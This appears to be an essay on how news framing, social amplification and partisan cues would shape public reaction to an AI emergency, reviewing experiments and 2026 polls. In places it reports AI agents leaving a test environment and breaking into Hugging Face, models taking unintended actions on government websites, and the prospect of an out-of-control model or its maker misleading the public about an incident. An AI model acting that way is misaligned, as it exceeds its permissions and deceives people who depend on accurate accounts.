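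A small, informal set of polls suggests that the same is true of arguments about AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of questions to about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument that it might, and estimated again. In the first round, where each argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them.

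In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3%. One of the 11 arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how convincing they find a message, including the message test in which jobs came first.

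The argument that experts are worried did worst, possibly because it mentioned that experts put the risk at around 5%. Many participants had started with a higher figure, so the expert estimate gave them a reason to worry less. A government that published a cautious estimate during an emergency could have the same problem.

Framing effects also fade. Chong and Druckman later found that when people hear competing messages at different times, the earlier arguments become harder to recall (cited in Druckman, Fein and Leeper 2012). People then usually give more weight to the latest message. This would make a long shutdown harder to sustain, because the most frightening reports would come first and stories about its costs would follow.

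A study summarised by The Journalist's Resource concludes that campaigns should communicate early, often and late. An early message can shape a first impression, and a late one makes up for the fading of earlier ones. It is less clear that repetition alone has much effect, because in an experiment with 1,324 people, seeing the same frame repeatedly did not systematically strengthen its influence. A hundred similar articles about an AI incident would therefore have far less than a hundred times the effect of one on someone who read them all, though they would reach many more people.

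*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that political framing has modest effects. The results for AI are similar. Framing may have even less effect once a subject has become a matter of party loyalty. In a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, summarised in *Framing Effects*, Bechtel and colleagues found that messages on either side made voters hold more firmly to their existing party attachments.

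Most people have no such settled view about isolating a data centre. News framing might therefore influence them most in the first days of an emergency, before the parties had taken sides and given their supporters a position to defend. Officials would also have to choose a response during those days.

### What AI news stresses

At least before 2026, most news about AI's harms had little to do with loss of control. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to find the 12,385 that reported harms and to sort those harms into seven categories. For each of four categories, the table gives the share of articles in each country that mentioned it. An article could mention more than one.

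| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

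Loss of control falls into a separate category for failures and limitations of AI systems. This category appeared in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, the highest shares in the sample. But it also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that ignores its own safety rules, so stories about AI escaping control must have made up a smaller share.

In the United States, the political leaning of a news outlet affected which of these stories its readers saw. When left-leaning outlets wrote about failures, they tended to describe unreliable or easily tricked systems. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to extinction and loss of control. They also mentioned malicious use most often, in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. But the two sides often suspected different culprits. Some right-leaning outlets accused the government of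 using AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-leaning ones worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

Readers would already be used to these stories when an ambiguous incident occurred. If an AI agent interfered with a voting system, some Americans might already suspect a political opponent, and a report that nobody had told the agent to do it could sound like an excuse. An attack on a water plant would be harder to see as partisan.

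Allaham and colleagues could collect only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, because many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their sample also ends well before the incidents of 2026, which gave journalists real examples of AI agents escaping their controls.

Economic harm was the most common subject in American coverage, and jobs were the most successful theme in the American message test. Years of coverage may have led people to worry most about jobs, as agenda-setting theory would predict. Journalists may also write about jobs because their readers already care about them. If coverage does set the agenda, a few months of reporting on loss of control could change public opinion more than any single article in an experiment, but nobody has measured this.

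### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a test with a real incident happened by accident. In the first round of the focus groups, in late July 2026, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round in August, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face became known, and the firm replaced the warnings with an account of what the agents had done. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophes that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible.

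This suggests that a concrete event persuades people better than a famous name, and the view that a visible disaster would prompt action depends on that. But the firm also changed other parts of the message. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people less intelligent. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the two versions, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the mention of Hugging Face.

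Most of the participants had never heard of the break-in before the session. An event can horrify people who learn about it and still have little effect on public opinion, because most people never hear of it. Experiments don't capture this problem because they show every participant the article.

A better test would follow people through a live incident. Researchers would recruit a panel in advance and, once an incident began, randomly assign its members to receive different coverage over several weeks. Some would see mostly evidence of the danger, some mostly the downsides of the response, and others both, in varying order. The researchers would ask separately how worried people were and whether they supported a particular shutdown. They would also record what people did, such as whether they stopped using the affected system, and question them again after the coverage had faded.

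No experiment on AI comes close to testing how news framing would change what people believe about a dangerous AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments and almost none examined attitudes to artificial general intelligence. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) showed some people competing messages, but these were tweets about whether AI image generators make real art, a question few people would worry much about.

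Continuous polling could fill part of the gap. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated daily poll that asks American adults whether they support developing AI further. By the end of May 2026, it had questioned 8,551 people over 766 days, or about 11 a day. At that rate, it takes about five weeks to collect the roughly 400 answers needed for a margin of error of five percentage points. The poll might detect a large and lasting change after an incident, but it would miss a panic that lasted only a week, and it could not show which reports had caused either.

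The full experiment would be hard to run. Researchers could not stop participants from seeing other news, so the groups would differ less than planned. They would also have to decide whether it was acceptable to send one-sided reports about a danger that might be real to people who might act on them. They would need the panel, the questions and an ethics board's approval before the incident, because the first rival explanations would appear within hours.

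## How other people's reactions spread or suppress alarm

Many people would first hear about an AI emergency from a friend, a colleague or a post online, after somebody had shortened the story and added an opinion. People would also check whether anyone else was worried. In experiments, talking about a danger tends to make it sound worse, while seeing other people do nothing makes it seem less serious.

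### Why news of a danger grows or shrinks

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why some accidents that harm few people cause enormous alarm. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory. Their "amplification stations" are the people and institutions that receive news of a danger, strengthen some parts of it, weaken others and pass on the new version. The paper's examples include scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaigners and groups of friends.

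The news travels between stations as signals, which carry conclusions, values and symbols as well as facts. A report about an escaped AI agent might include the number of computers the agent reached, a conclusion that its developer had been careless, and a picture of a robot with red eyes. Kasperson and colleagues expect more alarm when coverage is heavy, when the story is dramatic, and when experts disagree about the facts. Such disagreement can make people doubt that anyone understands the danger.

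An event also alarms people because of what it suggests about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting concern, since people know roughly how trains work. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. Few people understand AI systems, so a minor incident could have the same effect. Writing 38 years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Kasperson and colleagues also listed resignations "in conscience" by regulators or company officials, which suggest that managers are hiding something.

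Alarm then has effects of its own, which spread beyond the people and products first involved. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25%. Some of these effects increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation. After an AI accident, hospitals might similarly switch off unrelated AI tools, including some that had been catching doctors' mistakes.

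The same process can make a serious danger seem small. In 1988 Americans worried little about smoking, driving without seat belts, or radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Kasperson and colleagues point out that nobody could cope with worrying about every risk, and that experience can reassure people, as it does drivers whose journeys nearly always end safely. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has the same kind of reassurance. Agencies can play down a danger too. In 1984 the EPA knew that leaded petrol was a significant source of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because those were what worried the public.

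A common objection is that the framework describes public reactions better than it predicts them. Researchers can fit it to almost any outcome afterwards, as they can with Kingdon's policy windows. Kasperson and colleagues conceded that it was not a finished theory and that its predictive power was untested. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, which makes it hard to say what the stations are amplifying. Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability cascades is more specific about how a belief spreads. An official announcing a new AI incident could use the framework as a list of things to watch, but not to predict whether people would panic or be indifferent.

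### What people lose and add when they retell a warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested what happens when one person tells another about a possible danger. The topic was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people in Germany. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that gave different views of the chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

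Most of the facts were soon lost. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 of them, of which 13 reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People had also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also grew less alike. In the first conversations, on average 53% of what one chain discussed was missing from another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on breast-feeding and another on protests by Greenpeace.

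Opinions about the danger lasted longer than the facts. Both alarming and reassuring statements became rarer, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster, so a growing share of what remained was alarming. People who considered the chemical dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring statements, while those who were less worried tended to leave out the alarming ones.

Moussaïd and colleagues used a simple formula to describe how a listener's view changes:

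new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

Views range from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A message's score is the share of negative statements among its positive and negative ones, and *s* is how easily people are influenced. In the experiment, *s* was about 0.45, so someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58, a little less than halfway to the message's score of 0.8.

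When the researchers simulated long chains with this formula, the message drifted towards whatever the group already believed. A balanced message became alarming in a worried group and reassuring in a relaxed one. News of an AI incident might therefore frighten parents at a school gate and amuse software developers who use AI all day, without either group realising it had changed the message.

The evidence that people became more or less worried is weaker than the evidence about the messages. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the researchers measured people's earlier views by asking about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general. Some of the apparent changes in worry may come from the switch to asking about triclosan.

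In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared how people pass on information about nuclear energy, a dreaded technology, and food additives, which frighten people less. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, to pass written messages along 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements people wrote about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

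The negative share of the messages rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that alarm grows faster when people dread the subject. But the two trends did not differ significantly when compared directly, so it is safer to say that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall. People who dread losing control of AI might talk about it in a similarly negative way.

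The experiment also tested whether balanced facts could correct a distorted message. At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person received only the latest message, while another also received the original documents. People who received the documents distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for those who did not. They also added many more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than the other group's.

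A government that published a careful account of an AI incident might therefore correct many false details without making people much calmer. But each of these groups had only seven people, too few to rule out a moderate calming effect. Prior knowledge did seem to help, as people who already knew more about the subject passed on messages that were less negative and changed their own views less. This supports explaining the danger before an incident happens.

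Real conversations also differ from these chains. People can forward an official statement intact, hear from several friends at once, or phone someone who works at the hospital. They would therefore keep more of the facts than participants in the experiments did, but forwarding would preserve a frightening screenshot just as well as an official statement.

### The room full of smoke

People in the chains had to talk about a danger, but in many emergencies people say nothing and watch each other. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment that Yudkowsky later used to explain why people ignore signs of danger from AI. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent in the wall.

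| Who was in the room | Result within six minutes |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student with two actors who ignored it | 10% reported it (one of ten) |
| Three students | Somebody reported it in 38% of groups (three of eight) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students were when alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. The chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. Instead, students sat coughing and rubbing their eyes. Those who did nothing usually said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Most also said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people what would influence them in an emergency.

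Early in an AI emergency, staff at a bank might notice an AI agent opening accounts nobody had requested, see that colleagues at the next desk were still using it, and assume the IT department knew. Each person's calm would reassure the others. But the experiment with smoke from a vent was small, and the smoke was an ambiguous sign of danger. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of many experiments and found that other people's presence held bystanders back less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Other people's calm is therefore more likely to delay the response to the first odd signs than to a blackout that everyone can see.

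### Misjudging what other people think

The students in the smoky room may all have been worried while each thought the others were calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. It differs from ordinary majority influence because people are following what they mistakenly think is the majority view.

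The best evidence on how people judge each other's concern comes from research on climate change. In the worldwide survey data used in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others would. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley found that the public and political elites in the United States and China all underestimated support for climate action. People's guesses also leaned towards their own opinions, so those who cared about the climate guessed higher. In an experiment, support for climate policies rose after people learned what others really thought.

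Researchers do not seem to have measured whether people underestimate concern about AI in the same way. Americans may have a fairly good idea of how concerned others are, since newspapers often report polls in which most people want more regulation. But a person can know that the public worries about AI and still assume that nobody else would accept a week without it. It would be useful for researchers to ask people whether they would support isolating a data centre in an emergency, then ask them to guess how many others would. They should put the same questions to legislators, because legislators who underestimate public support might reject a measure that most of their voters would accept.

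If there is such a gap, publishing the real figures would be a simple way to narrow it. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how people come to misjudge each other's views, and suggests sharing accurate information in cultures with flexible norms. Publishing the figures could backfire if people turned out to overestimate support for a shutdown, because leaders would then become more cautious.

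### How similar crowds reach opposite outcomes

Even perfect knowledge of people's opinions might not reveal what they would do, because whether one person acts can depend on how many others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

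Suppose 100 firms use the same AI agent and have heard that it may be dangerous. Each firm will disconnect it once a certain number of other firms have, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with a threshold of 0 disconnects first. The firm with a threshold of 1 sees this and follows, which is enough for the firm with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have disconnected.

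If the firm with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first firm would still disconnect, but no others would follow, because each would be waiting for at least two firms to disconnect. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. Yet an observer would probably say that the first group was terrified and that the second had one eccentric member.

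In the second group, if one of the two firms with a threshold of 2 disconnected for its own reasons, the other would follow, and eventually all 100 would disconnect. A government could therefore have a large effect by persuading one well-known hospital or bank to act publicly. A false alarm could spread just as easily, because the firms respond to what others do, not to whether they are right.

Granovetter deliberately chose an example in which one person's change of mind can alter what the whole group does. In real groups, several people usually share each threshold, so one person seldom has that much effect. People also see only some of the others, give more weight to those they trust, and can act together if someone gives an order. The model still explains why public reactions to similar incidents could differ greatly even if public opinion differs little.

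### Whom people follow

Some people's reactions count for more than others'. A president who calls an AI warning exaggerated, for example, can influence millions of supporters. Polls offer some signs that Americans are dividing by party. In a late spring survey by YouGov (2026), Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to say that AI was advancing too quickly. An AP-NORC poll conducted from 24 to 28 September found a 22-point gap between the parties on a similar question, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Two other 2026 surveys asked about regulation, one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose party figures appear in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, and one reported in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial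 Intelligence* (2026).

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator, October | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

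The pollsters used different samples and wording, so the growth from 5 points to 22 may not be real. If it is, Republicans may be following President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. They also have their own reasons, as they are more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Americans were split on whether to slow down if this meant falling behind.

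Other findings are also consistent with people taking cues from their party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats, like their parties' leaders, were more likely than other people to want safeguards on what AI systems produce. In Jones's daily poll, Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and Congress. Jones suggests that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge of it. If so, the gap could reverse under a Democratic president.

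This evidence can't separate following a leader from choosing a leader one already agrees with, but an experiment can. In a study of American voters published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used several subjects on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some people about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they had heard, especially if they knew little about politics. Those subjects were familiar, such as taxes and the minimum wage. Isolating a data centre would be new to nearly everyone, which gives people more reason to rely on a leader they trust.

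Party leaders may still have less influence over opinion on AI than on those subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of people trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. Most people in both parties said it was highly important to keep AI under human control. Many Republican supporters have also been willing to go further than their leaders in restricting AI. In an experiment on deceptive campaigning with AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) asked whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. Of 1,477 respondents who mostly liked the Republican Party, 41% agreed.

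Independent experts could help reassure voters that a shutdown was not a political trick. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. But these experts would have to be available within hours, and those who know most about a particular model usually work for the company that made it. If experts disagreed in public, people could choose to believe the one who agreed with their party.

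### Asking a chatbot about the emergency

People can now also ask an AI system whether to worry about AI, and several large experiments suggest that its answer could influence what they think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. One of these, GPT-4o, changed opinions about 40% more through conversation than through a short written argument. When the researchers tuned a model to be as persuasive as possible, it moved people's opinions by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had initially disagreed with it.

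These changes are much larger than most of those in the experiments on news articles. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them large amounts of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the most persuasive model's claims were inaccurate.

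Chatbots have less influence when people have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for presidential candidates in the 2024 American election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around ten points.

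A chatbot could help to stop a false rumour about a rogue AI or help to spread it, depending on its instructions and whether its information is reliable. In experiments with 2,724 Americans, published in 2026, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good at persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory as to doubt it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect.

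The researchers told these chatbots to persuade people, and paid participants to talk to the chatbots. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether the water is safe might get a cautious summary of the news and barely change their mind. People may not ask a chatbot at all. In the AP-NORC poll, only 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. But millions already ask chatbots about medical symptoms and broken boilers, and "should I disconnect this?" is closer to those questions than to one about an election.

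If they did ask, many would get similar answers, because a few companies' models serve most users. In Moussaïd's chains, each group made different mistakes, so a person who heard from two groups might notice that their stories conflicted. A mistake in one popular model could reach millions of people in the same form within an hour, and friends who had asked the same model would confirm it. It could also prompt many people to react at once, whereas Granovetter's firms reacted one by one as they watched each other.

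There is also a conflict of interest when the emergency concerns the chatbot's own maker. A company could instruct its model to describe an incident as minor, and a model that was out of control might mislead people without being instructed to. Taking the model offline would prevent this, but many people would have planned to ask it what was going on. Officials would need to give them another source of information, and ideally tell them about it before the model went offline.

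## What the incidents and warnings of 2026 did to opinion and policy

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers, a researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The news covered all of this, so these months are the closest thing yet to a real test of the three predictions. But the events did little visible harm, so they are good evidence of how people respond to warnings but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a disaster.

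### From July to December

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Neither company had noticed at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. He also said that the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who had called Microsoft's chatbot misaligned in 2023, echoed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. By 12 September Dario Amodei had published a long essay asking America's top AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. The same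 month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It also postponed selling shares to the public, Pointer reports.

On 29 September major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, though it called the impact minimal. The surveys described below all predate that report, so they can't measure its effect. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

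### Who was paying attention

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most concrete of these events, but the September warnings seem to have been much better known. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the break-in. A month later, 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. A few focus groups are not comparable with a national poll, and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the difference is large. A likely reason is that a man who gives up his job and accuses his employer is an easier story to follow than a breach of a platform most people have never used.

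Attention to AI had not been building before then. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 78% of Americans surveyed in February and March said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% in June and July. Some of the second round of interviews took place in July, but most people probably answered before they could have heard much about the breach.

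Public attention to AI also doesn't mean that voters treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two. They may think that extinction is far off, or that no politician could prevent it, and care more about this month's rent. The September warnings may have made AI a higher priority, but a pollster would have to ask Jain's question again to find out.

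### What repeated questions show

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 44% expected more harm. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question word for word in March 2026, and 55% expected more harm. In Quinnipiac's third survey, published on 30 September 2026, the figure was 53%. Quinnipiac presumably used the same wording again, since it calls the result "little changed" from March.

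The whole rise therefore came before the breach, the resignation and the slowdown essay. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If September's was similar, the two polls could have missed a real increase of two or three points, but not a large one.

Other pollsters have repeated questions about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, though the 2021 wording was slightly different. Gallup (2026) asks about jobs, and Semafor reports that a poll by Gallup and Bentley University asks about harm.

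| Pollster | Opinion | Share of Americans who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
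| Bentley–Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

Only Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos asked their questions before and after the September warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since it began asking in March, but the poll questioned only 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

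Pew recorded the largest jump in the table, between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had just come out, and millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. Those months also included Sydney and the first public statements about extinction, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed. Since then Pew's figure has stayed within two points, through three years of incidents and increasingly capable models.

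The increase Quinnipiac found between 2025 and 2026 probably had more to do with work than with dangerous agents. Over the same 11 months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed Americans worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Some of the change came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on daily life fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points.

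Average opinion can stay steady while many people change their views. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, and their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order from most to least hopeful. Many must have moved in opposite directions, though some may just have answered carelessly. Opinion can also shift quickly on local issues. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the same two rounds.

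None of these questions is about catastrophe. Someone who became convinced in September that people might lose control of AI could still expect it to be useful at work, and would give Quinnipiac the same answer as before. The flat figures are good evidence that the warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general, but much weaker evidence about whether people came to fear a disaster.

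### Polls about extinction

For a Politico poll conducted from 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

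Press accounts of the Politico poll give no earlier result for comparison, and Quinnipiac reported no question about human survival in its two previous surveys on AI. Both polls show that worry was widespread in September, but not that the events of 2026 caused it. Landymore's headline, that most Americans are now "terrified", goes well beyond the data, because a person who calls a risk moderate may not be terrified, and "now" implies a change that the poll did not measure.

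Many Americans were already worried about AI before the summer. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll, completed on 2 March, in which 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. An earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, found 63% extremely or very worried about AI in general, up seven points in two years. Depending on a poll's wording, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans can appear to fear an AI catastrophe.

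YouGov has the best polling series on AI and human extinction because it has asked about the subject since 2023. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov then found that the share had risen after March 2025, so at least part of the increase came before the events of 2026. Its latest comparison, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, found that between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

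The question asks how concerned people are about the possibility of extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be very bad can honestly answer "very concerned". Because this flaw was there from the start, it affects the level of reported concern more than the trend.

If the events of 2026 frightened anyone, they seem to have frightened liberals. Yet in the Fox News poll that ended in March, very conservative voters and Trump's most committed supporters were among the most worried that AI would take control, at 63% and 61%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These questions differ too much to prove that the parties changed places during the year, but such a switch would fit the other signs that people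 take cues on AI from their own party.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. This is surprising, because 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September survey had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, such as a call to slow down their own business. They may also have already agreed with the warning.

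Even after a summer of stories about escaped AI agents, a Quinnipiac poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. An official trying to explain a loss of control over an AI would be talking to a public that expected a criminal or a foreign state to be responsible.

### What governments and companies did

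If public opinion had been driving policy, we would expect policy to change when opinion did. Answers to the questions about harm hardly changed between March and September, while attention and the position of company leaders changed a great deal in a few weeks.

Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in early September to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Public worry probably made the bill safer to propose, but Americans had been just as gloomy in March, so worry does not explain the timing. The breach in July and the warnings from inside the companies are better explanations, although Sanders may have acted before Coxon resigned. The bill had some unlikely sympathy on the right, where Trump's ally Steve Bannon was also calling for federal action. It had no prospect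 of a quick vote because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal, but political conditions did not yet allow the proposal to advance.

Trump's refusal to slow AI development did not follow general public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% preferred safe and responsible development, while 23% preferred staying ahead of other countries. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. His position was closer to that of his own supporters. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but nearly half thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. On 19 September, a week after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump announced plans for an "AI force".

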